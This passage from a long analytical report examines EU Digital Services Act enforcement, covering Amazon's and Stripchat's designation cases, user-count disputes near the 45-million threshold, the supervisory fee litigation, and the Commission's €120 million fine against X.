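In Courthouse News' *Europe alerts Amazon* (2025), Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of the think tank European Centre for International Political Economy, said the judgment showed that EU rules "prioritize convenience over a genuine risk assessment". In his view, the threshold treats size as a proxy for risk even for businesses that are nothing like social media, and it does not cover dominant national media and retail companies.

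The court asked whether marketplaces "may" cause the risks listed in the Digital Services Act. Almost any service that publishes other people's content may do so, so this test doesn't separate dangerous services from safe ones, and the distinction rests entirely on user numbers. The court also gave a weak answer to Amazon's argument that a platform that dominates a single country can threaten national elections while staying below the threshold. It replied that the EU has a democratic process too, and that such a platform is less likely to cause risks at EU level. Both statements are true, but neither reduces the risk to national elections.

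Convenience is still a serious reason to use a size threshold in a rule meant to ration regulators' attention. The competition lawyer Thomas Höppner told Courthouse News that treating platforms differently by size is not arbitrary, because large ones can create systemic risks that smaller ones typically do not. That is enough to justify requiring large platforms to look for risks.

Using size in place of risk is harder to justify for the duties that do not shrink when the risk is low: the yearly audit, the advertising archive, the recommendation option and the supervisory fee. As a fallback, Amazon asked the court to annul its designation only as far as it imposed the archive and the recommendation option. Lawmakers could similarly keep the threshold for risk assessment and audit, but let a service with a good record apply for relief from particular duties. This would be less work for the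 Commission than reopening the designation, because the audits would already supply some of the evidence.

### The two appeals

Both sides appealed to the Court of Justice, and both cases were apparently still pending in early December 2026. Amazon's appeal, C-40/26 P, challenges the ruling that upheld its designation, according to MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. After the judgment, the company repeated that the upper tier was meant for advertising-funded services that spread information and opinions, and that its store "only sells goods". Because the appeal is limited to points of law, Amazon will have little opportunity to add the evidence on costs and product safety that it lacked the first time.

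The Commission has appealed in a case that it won. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reported that the appeal, C-47/26 P, contests the General Court's decision to let Amazon challenge certain DSA provisions through a plea of illegality. If the Commission succeeds, a company could probably still dispute its user count or its status as a platform when it is designated, but it might be unable to challenge the upper-tier duties until the Commission fined it for breaching one. The Commission would also lose most of the authority of the General Court's defence of the threshold, because the ruling would mean that the court should never have heard Amazon's arguments.

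If the Court of Justice instead agreed with Amazon that the upper tier cannot lawfully cover marketplaces, it would annul the designation of Amazon Store. That would remove only one service from the tier, but Zalando, Temu, Shein and AliExpress could use the same reasoning, and the Commission would struggle to keep them there until lawmakers amended the Act. National regulators would then supervise these companies under the ordinary marketplace rules. A ruling against the advertising archive alone would have a much smaller effect, since Amazon would stay in the tier and keep its other duties. If the Court objected only to the lack of a rebuttal route, Parliament and the Council would have to add one, and decide what a company must prove and whether its duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence.

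## Adult sites and other services close to the 45-million line

Most designated services are far above the threshold. Of the 28 on the list that the European Commission updated in November 2026, 20 report at least 70 million users, so each could lose a third of its users and stay above the threshold. Counting errors matter for the other eight, which report figures fairly close to 45 million or have no agreed figure, and for undesignated services that report slightly less than 45 million. Four adult sites have tested the threshold the most.

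### Whose numbers the Commission used

The Commission designated Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos on 20 December 2023 and XNXX on 10 July 2024. It designated XVideos and XNXX based on the user numbers they reported. Pornhub and Stripchat had each reported far fewer than 45 million users, but the Commission used its power to rely on any information available to it and designated them anyway. It marks only these two entries on its list as its own determination.

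| Site | Company's figure | Commission's figure | Challenge in the General Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 33 million | Above 45 million | T-138/24, pending |
| Stripchat | 31.8 million | About 62 million in 2023, below 45 million by 2025 | T-134/24, dismissed 14 October 2026 |
| XVideos | 160 million | Same | T-139/24, apparently withdrawn |
| XNXX | 45 million | Same | T-486/24, apparently withdrawn |

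Outsiders cannot easily check how the Commission reached its figure for Pornhub. In November 2026, almost three years after the first three designations, the Commission's list still described the decisions on all four adult sites as "not yet available". Stripchat's court case has made much more information public.

### Stripchat and the visitors who left at once

Stripchat is a live-streaming site run by Technius, a company in Limassol, Cyprus. Technius put the site's audience at 31.8 million and the Commission put it at about 62 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*, which drew on the court's press release.

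Both figures came from estimates that Technius had taken from Similarweb, a firm that measures website traffic. The Commission accepted the estimates as credible and rejected only one adjustment, Technius's subtraction of "bounces", which are usually visits in which someone opens one page and leaves. ARTICLE 19's *Statement in Intervention* (2024), by its lawyer Martin Husovec, describes the dispute. ARTICLE 19 is a free-expression group that joined the case on the Commission's side.

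The two totals imply that this adjustment by Technius removed 49% of the audience, or about 30 million people. Removing 28% would have been enough to bring Stripchat below the threshold, so the Commission had to show that at least 44% of those people, or about 13 million, had been wrongly subtracted.

The DSA gives little support for the discount, because someone who opens a page of live streams has usually seen hosted content, even if they leave at once. In Zalando's case, the General Court let companies exclude accidental visits in which the person saw nothing, but many bounces last long enough for the person to see something.

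The arithmetic is also a problem, because a bounce rate is normally a share of visits, while the threshold is a number of people. If 49% of visits are bounces, bounces occur at random, and all 62 million people visit twice a month, then 24% of them leave at once both times and 76%, or about 47 million, stay at least once. With four visits each, about 58 million do. The true figure would be lower because real bounces are less random, since some people arrive by mistake and never return. Technius may have had a case for some discount, but 49% seems hard to justify.

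The General Court found the Commission's method correct and dismissed the action on 14 October 2026, as Baldari reported in *Il Tribunale UE conferma* (2026). Technius can still appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

### What ending a designation leaves in place

The Commission ended Stripchat's designation as a very large online platform on 27 May 2025, a year before the judgment, and the heavier duties lapsed four months later. Punto Informatico's report that Stripchat must now comply with those duties is therefore mistaken.

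The exit rule works slowly. It requires an uninterrupted year below 45 million users, so Stripchat must have fallen below the threshold by late May 2024, only about five weeks after its upper-tier duties started. It had those duties for 17 months, and for at least 16 of those months it had too few users to qualify.

A slow exit is still defensible. XNXX reports exactly 45 million users, so if a service could leave as quickly as it enters, small changes in traffic could move XNXX in and out at every half-yearly update. It would hire auditors and build an advertising archive, drop both, then start again. The drawback of a slow exit is that a service whose audience really has shrunk must keep meeting the duties for at least 16 months after it falls below the threshold.

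On 29 February 2024, Technius asked the General Court to annul the designation (official notice, Court of Justice of the European Union, *Technius v Commission*, 2024). The Commission later ended the designation itself, so the judges had to decide whether there was anything left to rule on. They held that Technius still had an interest in the outcome, according to the headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026).

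Technius had a reason to continue its case because ending a designation affects only the future, while a court that annuls one treats it as if it had never existed. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against Stripchat on the day it ended the designation. On 26 November 2025, two months after Stripchat's duties had lapsed, the Commission also set a supervisory fee for it, and Technius sued over that too, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*. An annulment of the designation would probably have removed the legal basis for both the proceedings and the fee.

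### Whether later data can undo a designation

Technius told the judges at a hearing on 13 November 2025 that new user data showed Stripchat should never have been in the tier (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). The court dismissed the action.

That fits the General Court's usual approach, which is to judge a decision on the facts and law when the Commission adopted it. The court applied this in June 2026 when, according to PwC's *Digital Markets Act*, it annulled the Commission's classification of Facebook Marketplace under that act because officials had looked only at the previous three years and ignored changes Meta made in late July 2023, before the decision. A company can therefore win by pointing to something the Commission should have considered at the time, but a later fall in users can only help it leave the tier, not overturn the original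 decision.

This is sensible when the audience has really fallen. If later numbers could cancel an earlier designation, no company would know whether its duties were binding, and a company facing a fine could hope to escape it if its traffic dropped before the judgment.

It is less clearly fair when the later data are a better measurement of the earlier period. Stripchat went from about 62 million users to fewer than 45 million in roughly five months, a fall of more than a quarter. Its audience may have shrunk that quickly, but the first estimate may also have been too high. Traffic firms estimate audiences from samples, and a better model can change their estimates for past periods as well as current ones. The Commission's best answer is that Technius itself chose Similarweb. The Commission could not give that answer if it preferred an outside estimate to a company's own server logs.

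A company that doubts an estimate therefore needs to object before the decision, and it may have only ten working days to do so.

### Pornhub, XVideos and XNXX in court

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, also sued in 2024, and its case was still pending when Peers updated his summary of the DSA litigation on 18 October 2026. The courts refused to suspend Pornhub's and XVideos' duty to publish advertisers' details while their cases ran, and Aylo lost its appeal against that refusal.

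The sources disagree about whether the XVideos and XNXX cases are still pending. Garot reports that the court removed both from its register on 12 February 2026, which normally happens when the applicant withdraws. Peers still lists them as pending. Garot is probably right, since she gives a date and the case numbers. Peers marks everything he has changed since February in bold, and that sentence is unmarked, so it probably predates his update. XVideos had little to gain from arguing about numbers, since its own user figure is more than three times the threshold.

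Stripchat's defeat makes Aylo's case harder, because the court has now accepted that the Commission can override a company's published figure. Aylo's chances depend on where the Commission got its number and which adjustments it refused. If Aylo also supplied the raw data, the two cases are very similar. If the Commission used an outside estimate that Aylo had never accepted, the court will have to decide how good such an estimate must be. It largely avoided that question in Stripchat's case because the two sides agreed on the data.

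### Just above 45 million

If XNXX's provider rounded its published figure of 45 million to the nearest million, the true count could be as low as 44.5 million, which is below the threshold. The designation stands because the published figure meets the test.

Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, reported 46.6 million users, 1.6 million above the threshold. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026 together with Reddit and ChatGPT, and Roblox has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The margin is 3.4% of its reported users. If one in 28 of those users was a duplicate, such as a child's second account, Roblox has fewer than 45 million real users.

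The Straits Times' *ChatGPT, Roblox to fall under strictest EU rules for platforms* (2026) reported that the rules would push Roblox to strengthen its child-safety controls. Children faced much the same risks when Roblox had 44 million users, but nobody could then require it to assess those risks as systemic.

LinkedIn has 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits a month, so it is further above the line than the first figure alone would put it. The second figure counts visits rather than people, so the two cannot simply be added. But even if logged-in users fell to 40 million, LinkedIn would be unlikely to leave the tier. It would do so only if fewer than 5 million other people made all the logged-out visits, at more than 26 each a month, or if most of those visits came from members who had not signed in.

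Zalando now reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. Only the second figure counts towards the threshold, but Zalando remains in the tier because the General Court left it to the company to prove any such lower number, and the Commission notes on its list that publishing companies' figures does not mean accepting their methods.

These marginal cases will probably become more common. The Commission designated most of the largest services in one batch in 2023, and newly designated services have usually only recently passed 45 million users. Of the four services designated in 2026, only ChatGPT reported more than 60 million users.

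### Telegram, just below it

The messaging app Telegram is the best-known service to have reported a number slightly under the threshold. It reported 41 million EU users in February 2024, and that August said only that it had well under 45 million. The Commission said at the time that it was checking the figure. Telegram was not on the Commission's list in November 2026.

If Telegram's count in February 2024 had missed 9% of its users, the true number would have been at the threshold. The Stripchat judgment confirms that the Commission could designate Telegram despite Telegram's own figure, so the Commission probably lacks the evidence to do so. Only Telegram's public channels and groups count towards the total. Most people read Telegram in an app, and a firm that estimates website traffic cannot easily tell whether someone opened a public channel or wrote to a friend. Stripchat, a public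 website, was much easier to measure from outside.

ARTICLE 19 argued in the Stripchat case that the Commission has a strong duty to investigate when a company's figures keep it out of the tier, because nobody else can do much about it. A member of the public could sue the Commission for failing to act, but would need evidence of the user numbers, which the company holds. The argument applies at least as well to Telegram. A service just below the line also gains from an undercount, which the Commission can correct only if it notices the error.

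### Small services that do harm

Before the General Court, Technius argued that an adult site has no political discussions or echo chambers and so does not pose the risks the upper tier exists for. ARTICLE 19 replied that the law also covers risks to children, privacy, and physical and mental well-being, and pointed to sextortion, images of child sexual abuse, and intimate pictures shared without consent. It added that a service's reach determines whether it enters the tier, and that its obligations then depend on how severe and probable its risks are.

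That does not help with a small service that turns out to be dangerous, because the adjustment happens only inside the tier. None of the dangers ARTICLE 19 lists depends on a site having 45 million users. A site with 2 million visitors that specialises in intimate images posted without consent could do more damage than a general adult site 20 times its size. In its November 2025 review, the European Commission repeated the lawmakers' view that very large services cause risks "different in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones. That may be true of risks to elections or public debate, where much of the danger comes from reach, but it is less convincing for the harm to a person whose intimate images are on the site.

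Smaller services still have a regulator. The Cypriot coordinator can enforce the ordinary platform rules against Stripchat, including the duty to protect minors, but it cannot demand the upper tier's risk assessments, audits and data access. Those are the tools for finding harms that nobody has yet reported.

There is little evidence on whether national regulators do this work, and some of it is discouraging. On 7 May 2025 the Commission decided to take Cyprus, Czechia, Poland, Portugal and Spain to the Court of Justice for failing to implement the DSA properly, including by not giving their coordinators the powers they needed. Pornhub and Stripchat are based in Cyprus, and XVideos and XNXX in Czechia. On 27 May the Commission ended Stripchat's designation, which made Cyprus its main supervisor again from late September.

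Also on 27 May 2025, however, the national coordinators announced a joint action to protect minors on smaller adult sites, so they were at least aware of the gap. The announcement is little evidence of results, and the Commission went further in its own work on Stripchat. In March 2026, ten months after ending the site's designation, the Commission issued preliminary findings against it. According to Punto Informatico, the problems included a lack of age verification.

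The exemption for small companies widens the gap because it covers even the duty to protect minors. ARTICLE 19 used the exemption's turnover limit to argue that any line is somewhat arbitrary, since a ten-person company with turnover of €10.1 million has duties that one with €9.9 million does not. Together, the exemption and the user threshold allow a ten-person adult site with 40 million visitors to operate without a risk assessment or a DSA duty to protect children. A regulator in its home state would have little to enforce against it under the DSA beyond the rules for hosts.

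Giving the Commission a general power to designate small, risky services would bring back the slow disputes about risk that the General Court wanted to avoid. Lawmakers could deal with the worst cases more simply by withdrawing the small-company exemption from any platform above a few million users. Such a rule would need only the user count that the DSA already defines. It would add work for the national coordinators, some of whom lacked full powers in 2025, but not for the Commission.

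## The supervisory fee cases and what supervision costs

The designated services pay yearly fees for the Commission's supervision. Under Article 43 of the DSA, the fees must add up to what the Commission expects to spend on that work. Each service's share is proportional to its number of active recipients, and a provider's total is capped at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year.

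The exact user count therefore matters more for the fee than for designation, which depends only on whether a service has reached 45 million users. Every extra million can increase the fee, and Meta and TikTok went to court over how the Commission had counted their users.

### From a budget to a bill

The Commission charges fees a year ahead, so the fees it charged in 2025 pay for supervision in 2026. It publishes an estimate of the next year's costs by the end of June and sets the fees in the autumn, and providers pay by 31 December.

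The European Commission's delegated regulation of March 2023 divides the estimated costs among the designated services, adjusting each service's amount for its number of users and the number of days it spent in the tier that year. The 0.05% cap then applies to each provider, so Google has one cap for its five services.

Meta's fee for Facebook and Instagram in 2023 was €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That was about a quarter of the €45.2 million the Commission had budgeted. Meta's net income for 2022 was $23.2 billion, or roughly €22 billion:

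€22 billion × 0.0005 = €11 million

Meta was therefore paying at or very near its cap. Digital Watch's *Meta and TikTok contest the EU's compliance charges* makes the common mistake of describing the fee as a flat 0.05% of income. That percentage is the maximum, and a provider with high profits and few users pays much less.

A provider with Meta's audience and a profit of only €200 million would have paid at most €100,000. A loss-making provider would have paid nothing, which the companies called unfair, according to Analytics Insight's *Meta and TikTok win EU court battle over Digital Services Act fees*. Under the same rule, OpenAI would owe nothing for ChatGPT's 159.1 million users in any year that followed a loss.

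The Commission still collects the whole sum. In June 2025 it estimated that it needed €54,819,372, and later that year it charged exactly that amount, so providers below their caps covered what the capped ones did not. Suppose three providers with 200 million, 100 million and 100 million users share a bill of €30 million. If the bill were split only by users, they would pay €15 million, €7.5 million and €7.5 million. If the third made a profit of €1 billion, its cap would be €500,000. If the other two split the missing €7 million by users, their bills would rise to about €19.7 million and €9.8 million.

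The cap makes sense for Wikipedia, which has a huge audience but no advertising. It is harder to defend for a company that is losing money because it spends heavily to grow. Such a company may need more supervision than an established one, and its competitors pay for that supervision.

### How many people the fees pay for

The Commission has to report each year on what it charged and spent. The figures below come from its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025 and 2026), except for the 2026 staffing plan, which comes from its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2025). Staff numbers are full-time equivalents working on tasks that the fee may cover.

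| Fees charged in | To cover costs in | Estimate or amount charged | Actual cost | Staff | Providers that sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | €45.2 million | €45.8 million | 81 | Meta, TikTok |
| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2 million | €42.6 million | 138 | Meta, TikTok, Google |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million | Not yet reported | 270 planned | Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando, Stripchat |

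At the end of 2025 there were 24 designated services, so the 138 people averaged fewer than six per service. Some of them ran databases, supported the board of national coordinators or handled recruitment and contracts, which left fewer for investigations. Two-thirds of the 138 were contract agents, and only 34 were officials or temporary agents.

Money has not been the main limit. The Commission spent €15.7 million (27%) less in 2025 than it had charged for that year. About half of the underspend was on staff. The Commission recruited 80 people that year, but later than planned. In 2024 it also hired more slowly than expected, and instead spent more than planned on outside contracts and IT. It will take the 2025 surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027, so the companies should get the money back through lower fees for that year.

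Growing the team from 138 to 270 in a single year would be a much bigger increase than any the Commission has managed so far. Its 2026 cost estimate allows for some of the new staff arriving partway through the year.

The other half of the 2025 spending went on contracts, software and outside expertise. The largest item was €5 million for the EU's Intellectual Property Office, which advises on counterfeits and other infringements on the designated services. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission's in-house group of technical specialists, received €1 million, down from €7 million in 2024. The drop is odd for a law so concerned with recommendation systems, although the payments may not match the work done in each year.

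The threshold also determines where the money goes. Of the €46.1 million the Commission spent on the DSA in 2025, 92% went on tasks that the fees cover. The remaining €3.6 million came from the EU's general budget and paid for guidelines, checks on national laws and help with enforcement against services outside the tier, among other things. Any help with enforcement against a small adult site that does serious harm would therefore come from this smaller share.

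A new designation does not by itself raise more money, because total fees depend on the Commission's estimate of its costs, not the number of payers. The four services designated in 2026 added to the Commission's work that year, but services already in the tier paid the 2026 fees. The Commission can plan for a larger team in the following year's estimate without competing with farm subsidies or research for a share of the EU budget. This makes it easier to cope with the extra work that comes from a threshold it cannot raise.

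### A counting method in the wrong kind of act

The Commission could not use the companies' published user numbers to divide the costs, because the companies had counted in different ways and some claimed confidentiality. Amazon's figure of "more than 45 million", for example, was too vague for calculating a share. The Commission instead applied one method to every service, using estimates from Similarweb and from Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use. It attached a description of the method to each provider's fee decision in November 2023.

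On 10 September 2025 the EU General Court annulled the decisions addressed to Meta (T-55/24) and TikTok (T-58/24). Its *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) in TikTok's case sets out the reasoning.

The court rejected TikTok's first argument, that the Commission should have relied on the providers' own figures and asked for more information if it doubted them. It found nothing in the DSA that prevented the Commission from using a common method. The fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, and the Commission had good reason to doubt that the companies' figures were comparable. The Commission could also use outside estimates, because the rules list "any other information available" as a source of equal rank.

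The Commission lost because it had set its method for counting users in the fee decisions themselves. These are implementing acts, which apply existing rules to particular cases. The DSA requires the "detailed methodology" for the fees to be set in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission adopts under powers given by the law. The Commission must consult experts from every member state before adopting one, and the European Parliament or the Council can block it. The 2023 regulation was a delegated act, but on counting users it only listed the sources the Commission could draw on, which the DSA had already done. The court held that the number of users is an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the method of counting them also belonged in a delegated act.

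The Commission replied that the annex merely explained its reasoning. The judges disagreed because the annex's title showed that it was a detailed method of calculation, and its wording, content and length showed that it was a general document meant for every provider. The Commission also said that a detailed method would need updating every year. But the DSA's recitals give changes in markets and technology as the reason for allowing delegated acts on this subject, so the court treated the need for updates as a reason to use one. The court also rejected an argument about protecting business secrets because the annex did not contain any.

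The method for setting the fees divided €45 million among competing companies, and a small change in it could move millions from one company's bill to another's. Member states have a say on fee decisions through an advisory committee, but neither they nor Parliament can veto them.

Because the court had found one reason to annul the decision, it did not rule on TikTok's other arguments. The company had also challenged the cap, the way the Commission divides up the fees and the staff costs it includes, and had said that the Commission did not hear it properly.

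### Why the twelve months have not started

The judges did not order refunds. They objected only to how the Commission had set the amount, not to the duty to pay, and repaying everyone at once could have left the Commission unable to supervise. They kept the annulled decisions in force until the Commission replaced them, for up to twelve months.

Garot counts those twelve months from the date of the judgment, as does de la Vega (2025) in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*. That would have made 10 September 2026 the deadline. Under the TikTok judgment, however, the period starts on the day the judgment "becomes final", which cannot happen while an appeal is pending.

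The Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. It also appealed in TikTok's case. Both appeals, C-744/25 P and C-745/25 P, were apparently still before the Court of Justice in early December 2026. The Commission had apparently not adopted a delegated act on counting users by then, but the deadline does not yet apply.

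If the Court of Justice rejected the appeals in the spring of 2027, the Commission would have until the spring of 2028 to replace decisions it took in November 2023. The General Court warned that a new method could also affect the fees for 2024. Correcting the fees would be awkward because the shares depend on each other. If a new count lowered Meta's share for 2023, other providers' shares would have to rise, but most of them never sued and have already paid. The Commission might have to cover the difference itself. An early delegated act would at least have protected the later rounds of fees, and the Commission could have adopted one without giving up its appeals.

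### One meaning of "active recipients"

The Commission argued that designation and fees were separate procedures with separate purposes, so it did not have to use the same figures for both. The court held that the number of active recipients must have one meaning throughout the DSA, reasoning that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted one count for designation and another for fees.

Garot concludes that the Commission must now adopt a single counting method for publication, designation and fees. The Commission's own 2020 proposal would have required it to set a method for designation, but lawmakers made this optional. The court has in effect made it compulsory again, an irony Garot credits the law professor Martin Husovec with spotting.

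That goes a little further than the judgment. The court annulled only fee decisions, and the article on designation still says that the Commission "may" adopt a method. Users can also be counted in two ways under one definition. But the Commission would find it hard to defend counting 50 million users of a service for its fee and 40 million for its designation.

A common method would have to settle questions that the courts have so far handled one company at a time:

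- how long a visit must last;
- whether to subtract people who leave at once, as Stripchat did;
- how to match one person's phone and laptop;
- what to do with a site that is only partly a platform.

The answers matter most for smaller and hybrid services near the threshold, as Brandstätter (2026) pointed out in August in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*.

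Fees also weaken the General Court's view, in Zalando's case, that overcounting does no harm. Suppose two services each have 100 million real users and share a €20 million bill. If one cannot tell when several devices belong to the same person and reports 150 million users, it pays €12 million and the other pays €8 million. The error does not affect designation, but it adds €2 million to the first service's fee and takes the same amount off the other's. The shares would not change if every service overcounted by the same proportion, which is why the Commission wanted one method for all of them.

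Outside estimates are a weaker basis for designation than for fees. If a traffic firm overstates every audience by 20%, each provider's share of the fees is still correct, but a service with 38 million users appears to exceed the 45 million threshold. Outside estimates also work badly for apps such as Telegram. A sensible delegated act would probably let a provider replace the estimate with its own server data if it counted users by the published rules. The provider would then have a reason to measure properly, and the Commission would not have to accept whatever method the provider preferred.

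### The later suits

By 31 March 2026 there were eleven fee cases before the EU courts, including the two appeals. Three concern the fees for 2024 and six those for 2025. Providers have still paid. Every provider paid its 2025 fee on time, and the only late payment for 2024 was Meta's, which arrived eight days late, with interest.

The applicants in the latest round object to the user figures and to the Commission's use of group-wide profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The second objection could matter more. The DSA caps the fee at a share of the provider's income, and the provider is often an Irish subsidiary, such as TikTok Technology Ltd in Dublin, which belongs to the Chinese group ByteDance. If only the subsidiary's profit counted, a group could lower its cap by booking its profits elsewhere, and companies that did not would pay more.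 The Commission's reading better fits the purpose of the cap, which is to keep the fee in proportion to what a company can afford.

Zalando's fee suit revives its dispute over which users to count. In its designation case, it told the court that the Commission had used different data for designation and for fees. If Zalando's fee is below the cap, it could be almost three times as high when based on its 74.5 million retail users as when based on the 26.8 million who see other sellers' products.

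Stripchat's case (T-70/26), which Technius filed on 3 February 2026, differs because the fee goes towards the costs of 2026, when the site was no longer in the tier. The Commission ended the designation in May 2025 and charged the fee that November. A service that was in the tier for only part of the year pays a smaller fee. If the Commission counted the days up to 27 May, Stripchat would owe about 40% of a full year's fee.

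Charging a service for a year after it has left the tier is less unfair than it looks, because services also get a free start. WhatsApp joined in January 2026, when other companies had already paid the fees for that year. Over a service's whole time in the tier, the late charge and the free start roughly cancel out. The Commission was also still working on its case against Stripchat in 2026. The General Court has upheld the designation, so unless Technius wins on appeal, it will have to show that the fee itself is wrong.

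## X and the first fine

The Commission's case against X, the social network formerly called Twitter, was the first to go from designation to a fine. X's size was never in doubt, since when the Commission accused it of breaches it had about 109 million EU users, more than twice the threshold.

The reasoning behind the fine is public in unusual detail. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026, and the Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

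### From designation to an action plan

| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | Designation | – |
| 28 August 2023 | Upper-tier duties begin | 4 months |
| 18 December 2023 | Commission opens proceedings | Under 4 months |
| 12 July 2024 | Preliminary findings | Nearly 7 months |
| 26 September 2024 | X replies | 2½ months |
| 5 December 2025 | Fine of €120 million | Over 14 months |
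| 15 July 2026 | Commission accepts X's action plan | Over 7 months |

X missed its first deadline, for a risk assessment due on 28 August 2023. The Commission received it on 14 September, after writing to X to ask about risks to elections. That December the Commission opened proceedings and divided them into four cases. One concerned illegal content and the assessment and reduction of risks, and the others concerned X's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers.

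Before issuing preliminary findings, the European Commission sent X five requests for information, interviewed researchers, tested X's systems itself and met the company four times, according to its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). It then gave X's outside advisers five days in a secure room with the full case file and twice extended the deadline for a reply. The longest delay came after X had replied, and its cause is disputed.

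### The three breaches

Twitter used to give its blue checkmark mostly to celebrities, politicians and other well-known accounts after checking who they were. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, anyone could buy one for $8 a month (Chan, 2025, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*). The label still described the account as "verified". According to *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application. Paying subscribers' replies also appeared more prominently. The Commission found that the design deceived users about who was behind an account.

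X's advertising archive worked too badly to be useful. Users had to choose one member state, one advertiser and a period, so they could not search by subject or find a campaign without knowing the advertiser. X also delayed each report by 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty, by making the browser check for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. Checking 50 advertisers in all 27 member states would require 1,350 reports, or 75 hours of waiting if they ran one after another. The archive was also incomplete, and a French research institute found only 58% of the advertisements that a sample of users had seen.

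X also had to let qualifying researchers study data that anyone can see on its site. It approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by that May it had rejected 95.8% of them, some only because the applicant worked outside the EU. Researchers could have collected public posts automatically instead, but X's terms of service banned this.

A national regulator could have enforced the ban on deceptive design against a smaller platform, but the other two duties apply only to platforms in the upper tier.

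### How the Commission set the fine

| Breach | Fine | What X had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive checkmark | €45 million | Stop calling accounts verified without a reliable check, explain the checkmark clearly, end misleading promotion of those accounts |
| Advertising archive | €35 million | Allow searches on several criteria, cut the delay, keep complete records, give working automated access |
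| Researchers' access | €40 million | Give free and prompt access, drop the extra eligibility conditions, stop banning researchers from collecting public data |

The DSA requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach. The Commission rated the checkmark breach "particularly serious" because it breaks an express ban and harms users directly. It rated the other two breaches "serious", noting that they harmed users only indirectly, by obstructing research and supervision. All three had lasted at least 27 months. The Commission reduced the fine because the law was new and this was the first decision under it.

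X argued that it should not be fined because the law was new, and that its independent audit showed the rules were open to interpretation. The European Commission answered that, on that reasoning, companies would face no penalties in a law's early years, which would in effect postpone the law. It also said it did not have to accept an auditor's conclusions.

The Commission considered the number of users again when it set the fine. X objected that every company in the upper tier has a large audience, so size could not show that its own breaches were grave. The Commission replied that deceiving more people does more harm. That is reasonable for the checkmark, and X's audience is large even among designated services. But the Commission did not show how it turned its ratings into amounts, citing competition cases in which the courts required it only to state the factors it had considered. A company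 can therefore see why X was fined most for the checkmark, but could not use the decision to estimate its own fine.

The maximum fine for each breach is 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover, so the limit depends on who counts as the provider. X argued that it was only the Irish subsidiary named in the designation. The Commission applied the concept of a "single economic unit" from competition law and counted everything Musk controls. It then made Musk, the subsidiary and two parent companies jointly liable, so that it can collect the whole sum from any of them. X gave the Commission turnover figures for only one parent, X Holdings, and these are redacted in the published decision. The three fines together came to less than 6% of X Holdings' turnover, which must therefore have been at least €2 billion. The fines would have been within the limit even without counting Musk's other businesses,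 but the wider definition would allow a much larger fine in future.

### Putting the breaches right

X had 90 working days to end the deception over checkmarks. It had already shown users a banner about the checkmarks between May and September 2025, which X said received over 90 million unique impressions. The Commission was not satisfied because the banner was temporary, each user saw it only once, and the misleading design stayed in place.

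X had to submit an action plan for the two upper-tier breaches. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised a faster archive with better search, free data for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid them from collecting public posts. The board of national coordinators concluded on 15 June that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points X must take into account.

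The board's objection matters because the audit is meant to show whether X has kept its promises. The Commission can still impose daily penalties if the audit's results are poor, but it will have to wait for them. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes, and the audit follows. By then the breaches will have lasted more than 40 months. The Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated in November 2026, records no daily penalty against X and no finding that it has fixed the checkmark.

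### The allegations still open

The Commission has not decided the case about illegal content and risk, which covers how X assesses and reduces systemic risks, including disinformation, and how it handles reports of illegal posts. According to Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act*, this case continued after the fine. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve documents and asked for technical access to its systems, almost certainly for this case, since the other three had already reached preliminary findings. Nearly three years after the proceedings began, the Commission has issued no preliminary findings on these allegations.

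X was fined for breaches that were visible from outside the company. Anyone could time a search in the archive, read X's terms or buy a checkmark, and the Commission described the alleged infringements as "self-explanatory". Fabbri points out that researchers could in principle have reached the same results without confidential information.

A charge of failing to reduce risk requires much more proof. The Commission has to show what danger existed, what X did about it, and why those measures were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. Most of the evidence is inside the company, and X can argue that another measure would have worked no better or would have suppressed lawful speech. The 2026 fines for Temu and AliExpress show that such cases are possible. But even the easy part of X's case took almost two years, and the fine does not measure how much illegal content or disinformation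 X's users saw.

Starting with transparency may still have some benefit. The Commission treated the obstruction of researchers as more serious because it hampered supervision of X's risk duties. If outsiders get the data, they may find evidence for the slower case on those duties.

### Grok

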